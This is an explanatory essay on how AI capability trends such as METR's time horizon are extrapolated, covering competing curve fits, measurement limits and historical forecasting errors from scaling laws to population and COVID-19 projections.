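The product of staggered logistic curves can resemble an exponential. Ge and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which k identical curves reach their inflection points at equal intervals. At first all k curves grow together, so the product's growth rate is k times that of a single curve. Each time a curve saturates, the rate falls by one curve's share, until the last one saturates and progress stops. With only a few noisy data points, this gradual slowdown is easy to mistake for a straight line on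 a log graph.

In this simplified case, the growth rate can fall but never rise, but in METR's data, horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before. The fitted model can reproduce this speed-up because of the 1 in its formula. The reasoning term adds almost nothing while it is small, and growth speeds up when it becomes large.

The fitted model assumes that no third technology arrives. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and leave experts in the field to judge whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is likely.

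### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI ran a fairer comparison in April 2026, judging curves only on models they had not been fitted to. It used four measures of capability: its own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. For the time horizon, it first fitted each curve to the models released up to January 2024 and predicted the later ones. It then added one model at a time to the fit and predicted the remaining ones again. It had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after the last model in each fit.

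The eight candidates, from slowest to fastest growth, were:

- a single straight line
- separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models
- a straight line with at most one break
- a line with an extra logarithmic term that makes it steepen slowly
- a quadratic
- a power of time greater than one
- an exponential
- a hyperbola

For the time horizon, these curves describe the logarithm, so the straight line means that the horizon itself grows exponentially, and the exponential curve means that its growth rate also grows exponentially.

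On three of the four measures, progress had sped up compared with a single line through the data since 2023. The separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. Reasoning models started higher, and their line rose two to three times as fast. But several of the other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on any one measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. This matters for extrapolation because a steeper line and a hyperbola can agree over six months and differ greatly after three years.

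The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted it best. Models there get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Developers have not focused on this setting in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real change of pace. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

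None of the eight curves was a logistic. Epoch AI also allowed the smooth curves to bend only upward, so only the two kinds of broken or separate line could represent a slowdown. The test therefore didn't directly compare acceleration with Ge and colleagues' hypothesis. A logistic would probably have done badly on the time horizon, though, because it bends downward on a log scale, and the curves that bent upward did better than the straight line.

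The winning pair of lines also depends partly on hindsight. A forecaster at the start of 2024 could not have drawn the line for reasoning models, because OpenAI released the first of them that September.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reached a more sceptical conclusion using a different test. Four reasonable curves fitted METR's data about equally well, with nearly identical calibration, but gave very different forecasts. Moss scored them by leave-one-out prediction, which hides one result at a time and fits the curve to the rest, including later results. A curve can score well by estimating a missing result from those on either side, so the scores don't show how far ahead it can predict.

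### Which doubling time?

Even forecasters who agree on an exponential must choose its growth rate, and METR's January 2026 update shows how much their choices can differ. METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The last column below extends the new estimate for Opus 4.5, 320 minutes in November 2025, to the end of 2026 at the new rate.

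| Models in the fit | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 22 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 45 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 124 hours |

The first row barely changes because METR kept its old estimates for the models before 2023. In the other rows, the new tasks made progress look faster, mostly because they lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. The estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so they measure a slightly different trend.

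The starting date matters even more than the choice of tasks. Moving it from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by more than half and multiplies the forecast for the end of 2026 by almost six. A later start is better if the trend changed when reasoning models arrived, but it leaves fewer models to fit the curve to.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, METR had added tasks that were more open-ended or were estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

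That also counts against Ge and colleagues' second model, though it doesn't quite refute it. Once a logistic curve has passed its inflection point, its value can no longer double. Both logistics in the model had passed theirs by 6 June 2026, so under the model the horizon can never reach four times its value on that date. If the horizon doubled every four months, the pace that Newsroom America gives for METR's original plot, it would reach that limit by early February 2027.

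The update was less impressive on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Epoch AI's suspicion that the acceleration is strongest where a computer can check the work. A forecaster who extrapolates the time horizon trend can't assume that it also applies to choosing a research direction.

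#### A reason the rate might not stay constant

A fixed doubling time may also be the wrong assumption if AI systems speed up the research that improves them. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarizes an investigation of this at Anthropic, which METR published in November 2026. An internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index rose about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. The investigators thought automation probably explained the large majority of why progress was still running at the faster pace. Most of the evidence they found most informative is redacted, so outsiders can't check this conclusion.

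Cotra calculates that algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the pace of capabilities progress on their own, because capabilities also depend on training compute. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because good ideas get harder to find, Cotra raises the figure for today to perhaps ten times, and calls it very uncertain.

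Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That forecast depends on the feedback between AI and research continuing to speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down. One year of faster progress is little evidence that this will continue.

### Forecasters who missed in opposite directions

Like the logistic forecast, a forecast of very fast progress in 2025 also went wrong. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, written that August, Greenblatt (2025) recalled having found it reasonably plausible that the time horizon would reach eight hours by then, because developers were scaling up reinforcement learning enormously. The newly released GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours on METR's original tasks.

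Progress had sped up, but not by that much. Greenblatt put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 over the longer record. Several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had not produced a very large jump.

Cotra erred in the other direction. On 14 January 2026, when Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at about five hours, Cotra forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra had already raised the forecast above that in case the recent, faster pace was real.

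Opus 4.6 was then estimated to have a time horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on 5 March, Cotra said the January forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. Even at the old doubling time of 196 days, 12 hours in early February would become about 38 hours by the end of December, just short of the forecast's 80th percentile. At a doubling time of 131 days, it would become 69 hours. Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, since its interval went up to 66 hours, but the January median would look right only if the estimate was considerably too high.

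The two misses are only a few months apart on the same curve. An eight-hour horizon was too high a forecast for August 2025, but by the following February METR's best estimate was well above eight hours. Anyone who had judged the argument about reinforcement learning by GPT-5 alone would have concluded that it had failed, when its forecast may have been about six months early.

### How much weight can the vertical axis bear?

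The time horizon is a statistical estimate that becomes less certain as models improve, but all these forecasts treat it as an exact measurement. To estimate the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the system fails as well as tasks it passes. By early 2026, the leading systems were passing most of METR's tasks. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest.

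A few tasks can therefore decide a headline number. shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, counted 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models of the time, so solving one or two more would raise the horizon noticeably. Most of the 14 involved cybersecurity or machine-learning engineering, and OpenAI has said that it targets these skills when training its coding models. If developers train hardest on the kinds of work that METR tests, the horizon will grow faster than ability at software work in general, even if no one is cheating.

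Small statistical choices also matter more near the top of the range. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, Barry (2026) describes a mistake in the fitting procedure that METR had recently corrected. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. Kwa (2026) explains a further problem with horizons at 80% reliability in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*. The success curve has only two constants, so it can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately. If a model improves only on very hard tasks, the whole curve flattens, and the model's 80% horizon can fall.

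#### Does ten times longer always mean the same thing?

The formula for the probability of success assumes that task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, using a spline, a flexible curve, to convert human time into difficulty. The new estimates predicted results on held-out tasks better than the old ones, chiefly for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

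The spline was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. Tasks of those lengths were about equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's graph.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and one of their results supports a version of it. Their method also gives each system an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into hours. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons very closely (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons do. METR's straight line may therefore track a steady rise in ability even where its values in minutes and hours are inaccurate.

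The task-length labels are a serious problem for extrapolation. METR's public tasks stop at about 30 hours, and the relationship between length and difficulty may not hold for longer ones. If ability rises by one unit a year, and each unit of difficulty corresponds to a tenfold increase in task length up to 30 hours but only a threefold increase beyond, the time horizon would grow tenfold a year and then slow to threefold, even though the pace of AI progress had not changed. If difficulty instead barely rose with length over some range, the horizon would suddenly grow faster. A forecaster who extends the time horizon past the longest tasks is therefore extrapolating both AI progress and the difficulty of long tasks.

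#### Levels and slopes

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how the measurement of human task times affects METR's time horizons. METR treats each task's time as exact, though it often comes from a few people or from an estimate. Including that uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting the people who tried and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

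The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number shifts the line on a log graph without changing its slope. But the shift does change the date at which any given horizon is reached. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which at four months per doubling moves that date by almost five months.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the line, and ErnestScribbler couldn't rule one out without more data from METR. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take a typical engineer. The newest models' horizons would then be longer than METR reported, and the true doubling time would be even shorter.

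A larger worry is that horizons on test tasks may not describe ordinary work. METR's tasks are well specified and a program can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

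Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this gap makes the extrapolations useless as a guide to real work. OpenAI and Google had released data on how AI performs in their internal use. Naam compared these data with 80% horizons projected for the same models from their scores on Epoch AI's index. The projections were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, the ratios were 111 and 114.

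Some of that gap may come from the projections, which are conversions from another index, not METR's own measurements. They also use the 80% horizon, the less reliable one. Moss thinks METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. But METR expects its tasks to make AI systems look more capable than they are, so a large gap in Naam's direction is unsurprising.

If the gap stayed at 33 times, it would be a limited problem for the trend. That is about five doublings, so at four months each, real work at OpenAI would follow the projected path about 20 months late. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the projections did from June to October 2026. If that continues, everyday work has a longer doubling time than the projections, and a fixed delay wouldn't explain the gap. But four months is a short time to measure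 a growth rate, and staff may give better models harder work of the same length, which would hold the internal figure down.

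## Where have extrapolations gone wrong, and which assumption failed?

The forecasts of METR's time horizon are at most a couple of years old. Older extrapolations, some from outside AI, have had more time to fail, and we can usually tell which assumption about the unseen part of the curve was wrong.

### A wrong exponent carried to larger scale

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, looked for the best balance between model size and text, using models that ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They found that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the number of training tokens as C^0.27. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9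 times as much text.

This advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, yet all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. Three methods of analysis gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for model size, so parameters and text should grow at about the same rate. The gap between 0.73 and 0.50 multiplies the error in model size by 1.7 with every tenfold increase in compute:

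| Compute | Best size by the 2020 rule | Best size by the 2022 rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 4.7 billion | 2.9 billion | 1.6 |
| 5.76×10^23 FLOP (Gopher's budget) | about 485 billion | 67 billion | 7 |

The top row is Hoffmann and colleagues' own comparison, and the 485 billion figure comes from extending the 2020 rule in the same way. To test their rule, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better on 51 of the exam's 57 subjects.

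Because of this mistake, Gopher used about three times as much compute as it needed to reach its loss, according to Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted formula. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of their data and refitted the formula, which lowered the estimate to about twice. The refit also moved the third method's exponent from 0.46 to 0.51, far outside the original 80% interval of 0.454 to 0.455.

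#### Why the exponent was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, which Kaplan and colleagues had not adjusted to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found that this explained little. They reproduced the 2020 set-up with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then changed one thing at a time:

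| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 paper's | 0.84 |
| Also count the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup, in which the learning rate climbs to its full value | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Drop the decay, but tune the batch size and optimizer for each model size | 0.50 |

The table starts at 0.84 instead of 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw result was 0.88, which they lowered to 0.73 to correct for batch size.

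The problems all affected small models most. Leaving out the last layer understates the compute of the largest models by about 10% and that of the smallest by about 90%. The warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens whatever the model's size, so small models had to train on more text than they needed to get past it. As a result, the best amount of text seemed to grow slowly with compute, which made the best model size seem to grow fast.

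*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) starts with Hoffmann and colleagues' law and gets close to Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.73 by leaving out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers, as Kaplan and colleagues had. The paper estimates that embeddings make up 83% of a model with a million other parameters, 50% of one with ten million and 5% of one with a billion. Because this share falls as models grow, leaving embeddings out turns the relation between compute and the best model size into a curve. A straight line fitted to that curve over the range of sizes in the 2020 paper has a slope of 0.74 to 0.78.

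Pearce and Song attribute much of the discrepancy to how the 2020 paper counted parameters, while Porian and colleagues attribute a large share to warmup and tuning. They disagree partly because Pearce and Song tried to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues started from the raw exponent of 0.88.

The 2020 data showed little sign of a problem. Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation from straight lines at the top of their range, and Porian and colleagues found a possible reason. Poor training settings made the small models' losses too high, and leaving the last layer out of the compute count made that compute look too low. These errors almost cancelled on the graph of loss against compute, so the line looked right even though the advice drawn from the same runs was wrong.

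Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to break down eventually. Two of their formulas contradicted each other at around 9×10^23 FLOP and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. Gopher's compute budget was just below that point, but the wrong exponent had already been misleading developers at smaller scales.

The 2022 rule may also need revising. Hoffmann and colleagues got different slopes when they fitted the first, middle and last thirds of their results separately, and they warn that they may still be overestimating the best size for large models. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested both papers' loss formulas on runs with a different ratio of text to parameters from the runs used to fit them. The typical error was about seven times the uncertainty estimated from the fit for the 2020 formula, and five times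 for the 2022 one.

### A slow trend that suddenly sped up

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced a test of 12,500 competition problems in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). The best model scored 6.9%. They calculated that if accuracy kept rising linearly with the logarithm of model size, reaching 40% would take about 10^35 parameters.

Such a number comes from extrapolating the results for the four sizes of GPT-2 they tested. Accuracy rose from 5.4% at 0.1 billion parameters to 6.9% at 1.5 billion, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, the remaining 33 points would take another 26 tenfold increases.

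In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who helped create the MATH dataset, opened a contest with prize money for forecasting the best score on it in June of each of the next four years. The median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%, as Steinhardt reports in *AI forecasting one year in*. The forecasters were right to expect progress to speed up, but they had forecast scores of 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Models almost reached the level forecast for 2025 three years early.

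The 50.3% came from Minerva, which Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, made by training Google's PaLM models further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Their results separate the effect of size from the effect of the new methods:

| | 8 billion parameters | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 1.5% | 4.4% | 8.8% |
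| Minerva, one answer per problem | 14.1% | 27.6% | 33.6% |
| Minerva, most common of many answers | 25.4% | 43.4% | 50.3% |

Scaling alone still raised scores slowly. PaLM gained less than five points from its last increase in size, which was nearly ninefold, and at that rate it would need about 2×10^18 parameters to reach 40%. Minerva passed 40% with 62 billion, so the estimate of 10^35 was 24 orders of magnitude too high as a prediction of the size at which models would reach that score. But the estimate came with the caveat that scaling would not be enough and that large gains would need new algorithms, which is roughly what happened. The assumption that failed was that the training recipe would stay the same.

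Chance also affected how wrong the contest forecast looked, because a forecast's error can change sign overnight when progress comes in jumps. Minerva came out on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. The best published score before it was 6.9%, so if Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low.

The forecasters were still too confident, even allowing for the timing. The result was far out in the tail of their distribution, partly because the contest's software limited how wide a forecast could be. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety for a forecast without that limit. Samotsvety gave about a 25% chance that the score would exceed 50.3% by 2026, and the score reached that level four years early.

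Forecasts made after Minerva did better. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the next year's score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's July 2022 forecast. Steinhardt had listed specific improvements that researchers might make and estimated how much each would add. Some estimates were wrong and the list omitted one source of improvement, but the method did not depend on the old trend continuing.

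### A slowdown expected too early

Scott Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten ranks three cases in which forecasters expected a trend to level off and it didn't. The logistic fit to METR's time horizons comes first, followed by projections of solar power and then the United Nations' projections of birth rates.

The solar projections come from the *World Energy Outlook*, which the International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes every year. In edition after edition, the IEA projected that yearly additions of solar capacity would stay nearly flat or dip, but actual additions kept growing. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the IEA projected 244 gigawatts for 2030. The world passed that level in 2016.

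The IEA says that its scenarios are not forecasts. The main ones show what would happen under policies that governments have already adopted or announced, so a later subsidy doesn't prove them wrong. But they also depend on assumptions about how much solar panels will cost and how fast factories can expand, which can be wrong even if policy stays the same. Readers who treated the scenarios as forecasts made the further mistake of assuming that governments would add no new support for solar, when they had been strengthening it for years.

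The UN's central birth-rate projection, called the medium variant, is closer to a real forecast. In recent editions it has been the median of thousands of simulated paths, while the high and low variants are hypothetical scenarios that add or subtract half a child per woman. The simulations draw on past experience, including countries where very low birth rates recovered, so the simulated rates tend to level off or rise once a country's rate is low.

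In several countries the fertility rate kept falling. South Korea's fell from 1.24 children per woman in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023, so a projection that levelled off at the 2015 value would have been 72% too high by 2023. Alexander notes that South Korea's decline may have flattened in 2025, while Chile's and Colombia's continue.

The UN and the IEA both had a sound reason to expect a slowdown eventually, since birth rates can't fall below zero and solar power can't grow faster than the economy forever. But neither limit helps forecast the next five years, and both organizations predicted the slowdown too early.

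### A turn that was missed or had the wrong shape

#### World population, 1960

In November 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, gave a date on which the world's population would approach infinity: Friday 13 November 2026. They had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the year 0 to 1958. Unlike in exponential growth, the growth rate itself rises with the population N, so that

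dN/dt = a·N^(1+k)

The best fit for k was close to 1. The solution is then a hyperbola,

N ≈ 1.79×10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The population doubles each time the years remaining until late 2026 are cut in half, so the doublings come faster and faster.

World population kept up with the curve for decades. Umpleby published an update in *Science* in 1987 called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date. It fell below the curve around 2000. For 2020, the formula gave 27 billion people, but the actual population was 7.8 billion.

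The growth rate had peaked much earlier, at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s. The hyperbola implied about 1.6% at that time, so the population got ahead of the curve. By 1987 the hyperbola required 2.5% a year, but actual growth was about 1.8% and falling. The total population was still ahead of the forecast because it had not yet lost all of its lead from the 1960s. A plot of the growth rate would have shown the forecast failing about 20 years before a plot of the total did.

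The fit also left the date fairly uncertain. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a curve with k = 1.17 and a doomsday around 2100 fits reasonably well too. It attributes the failure to the model's lack of a limit on resources, but birth rates fell across much of the world without any general shortage, so the missing limit may not have been a physical one.

Like the IEA, von Foerster and colleagues had attached a condition. Their subtitle makes the prediction depend on growth continuing as it had for the previous two thousand years. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* lists further conditions, including no nuclear war and an unlimited supply of food. An infinite population is impossible, so it was clear in advance that the curve would fail, but the formula could not predict when.

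#### The population of the United States, 1920

Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed made the opposite mistake. In 1920 they fitted a logistic curve to US census counts from 1790 to 1910. The curve had an inflection point in 1914 and a ceiling of 197 million people.

The forecast was very accurate for a generation. The curve gives 149 million for 1950, and the census counted 151 million. But the baby boom was under way by then, and immigration later rose. The population passed the predicted ceiling around 1967 and reached 331 million in 2020, compared with 190 million on the curve.

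Pearl and Reed's constants closely match the pattern that Sandberg and colleagues found in early logistic fits. The inflection point was four years after the last census in the data, and the ceiling was 2.1 times that census's count. The projection also depended on the assumption that the ceiling would never change, although the number of people a country can support, or will admit, changes with its technology and laws.

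Both population forecasts stayed accurate for about 40 years after their last data point. Then one became too high and the other too low, so the earlier accuracy did not show that either formula was right.

#### COVID-19 deaths, 2020

The first COVID-19 model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, predicted the peak in daily deaths at about the right time but got the shape of the curve around it wrong. The model fitted an S-curve to cumulative deaths. The slope of that curve, which represents daily deaths, was a symmetrical bell, so daily deaths had to fall as fast as they had risen.

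In early April 2020 the IHME forecast about 60,000 COVID-19 deaths in the United States by 4 August. Daily deaths peaked in April, as the model predicted, but then declined slowly. The total passed 60,000 before the end of April and was about 155,000 by 4 August, 2.6 times the forecast.

There was no good reason to expect symmetry, because the rise depends on how fast a virus spreads before people respond, and the decline depends on how much their response reduces the spread. If daily deaths double every 3 days before the peak and halve every 30 days after it, ten times as many people die after the peak as before it, while a symmetrical curve predicts equal numbers. In May the IHME switched to a model that represented transmission directly.

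### Do the errors lean one way?

The table compares the cases that have clear numbers:

| Case | Forecast | Outcome | Error | When the forecast expected a turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model size at Gopher's budget | 485 billion parameters | 67 billion | 7 times too high | No turn involved |
| MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 4 times too low | Too late (the speed-up came sooner) |
| World solar capacity | 244 gigawatts in 2030 | Passed in 2016 | 14 years late | Too early |
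| World population, 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 3.4 times too high | Too late |
| US population, 2020 | 190 million | 331 million | 43% too low | Too early |
| US COVID-19 deaths by August 2020 | 60,000 | 155,000 | 2.6 times too low | About right, but the decline was too fast |

These errors are hard to compare because their size depends on the date of the check. The 1960 population forecast was about 12% too high for 2000 and more than three times the actual figure for 2020, and it gives an infinite population for November 2026. Pearl and Reed's error grows much more slowly because, once a logistic curve has levelled off, the gap widens only by as much as the real population grows.

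With the UN's birth rates and the logistic fit to METR's data included, four extrapolations placed the turn too early and two placed it too late. The Inverse Scaling Prize tasks with U-shaped trends would add several more to the late group, because extrapolating their early decline would have missed the recovery.

But a count like this can't show whether forecasters more often predict slowdowns too early or growth for too long, because people choose famous failures to make a point. Alexander was collecting slowdowns that people had predicted too early, so all three examples are of that kind. Someone writing about hype would collect predictions of endless growth. Forecasts that turned out fine rarely make either list, so the lists don't show how often each kind of forecast fails. The total also depends on whether we count the IEA's yearly projections as one mistake or a dozen.

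Timing also distorts the list of failures. A forecast that growth is about to stop can fail within months, as the logistic fit to METR's data did, while a forecast of continued growth fails only when growth stops, which took about 40 years in von Foerster's case. So while a trend is still rising, most recorded failures will be predictions of a slowdown that came too early, even if many current forecasts of continued growth will also turn out to be wrong.

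Forecasts that people registered in advance, on questions chosen before anyone knew the answers, are better evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for five benchmarks with the results:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 88% | 80.9% |
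| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, two were clearly too low and one was too high. In the first year of Steinhardt's contest, the forecasts were too low on three of the four benchmarks and too high on the fourth, which tested how well image classifiers resist deliberate interference.

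Seven of the nine forecasts were too low. If errors in each direction were equally likely, seven or more would be too low 9% of the time. That figure assumes the forecasts are independent, but one new model can raise several scores at once. Open Philanthropy cites an older review, from 2021, of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had instead expected progress to be faster than it was.

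The two results may both be right for their own periods. The nine benchmark forecasts cover 2021 to 2025, when new training methods and then reasoning models sped up progress on several measures. Forecasters who project recent rates will be too low when progress speeds up and too high after it slows down, so it isn't safe to correct forecasts for one period using the bias measured in an earlier one.
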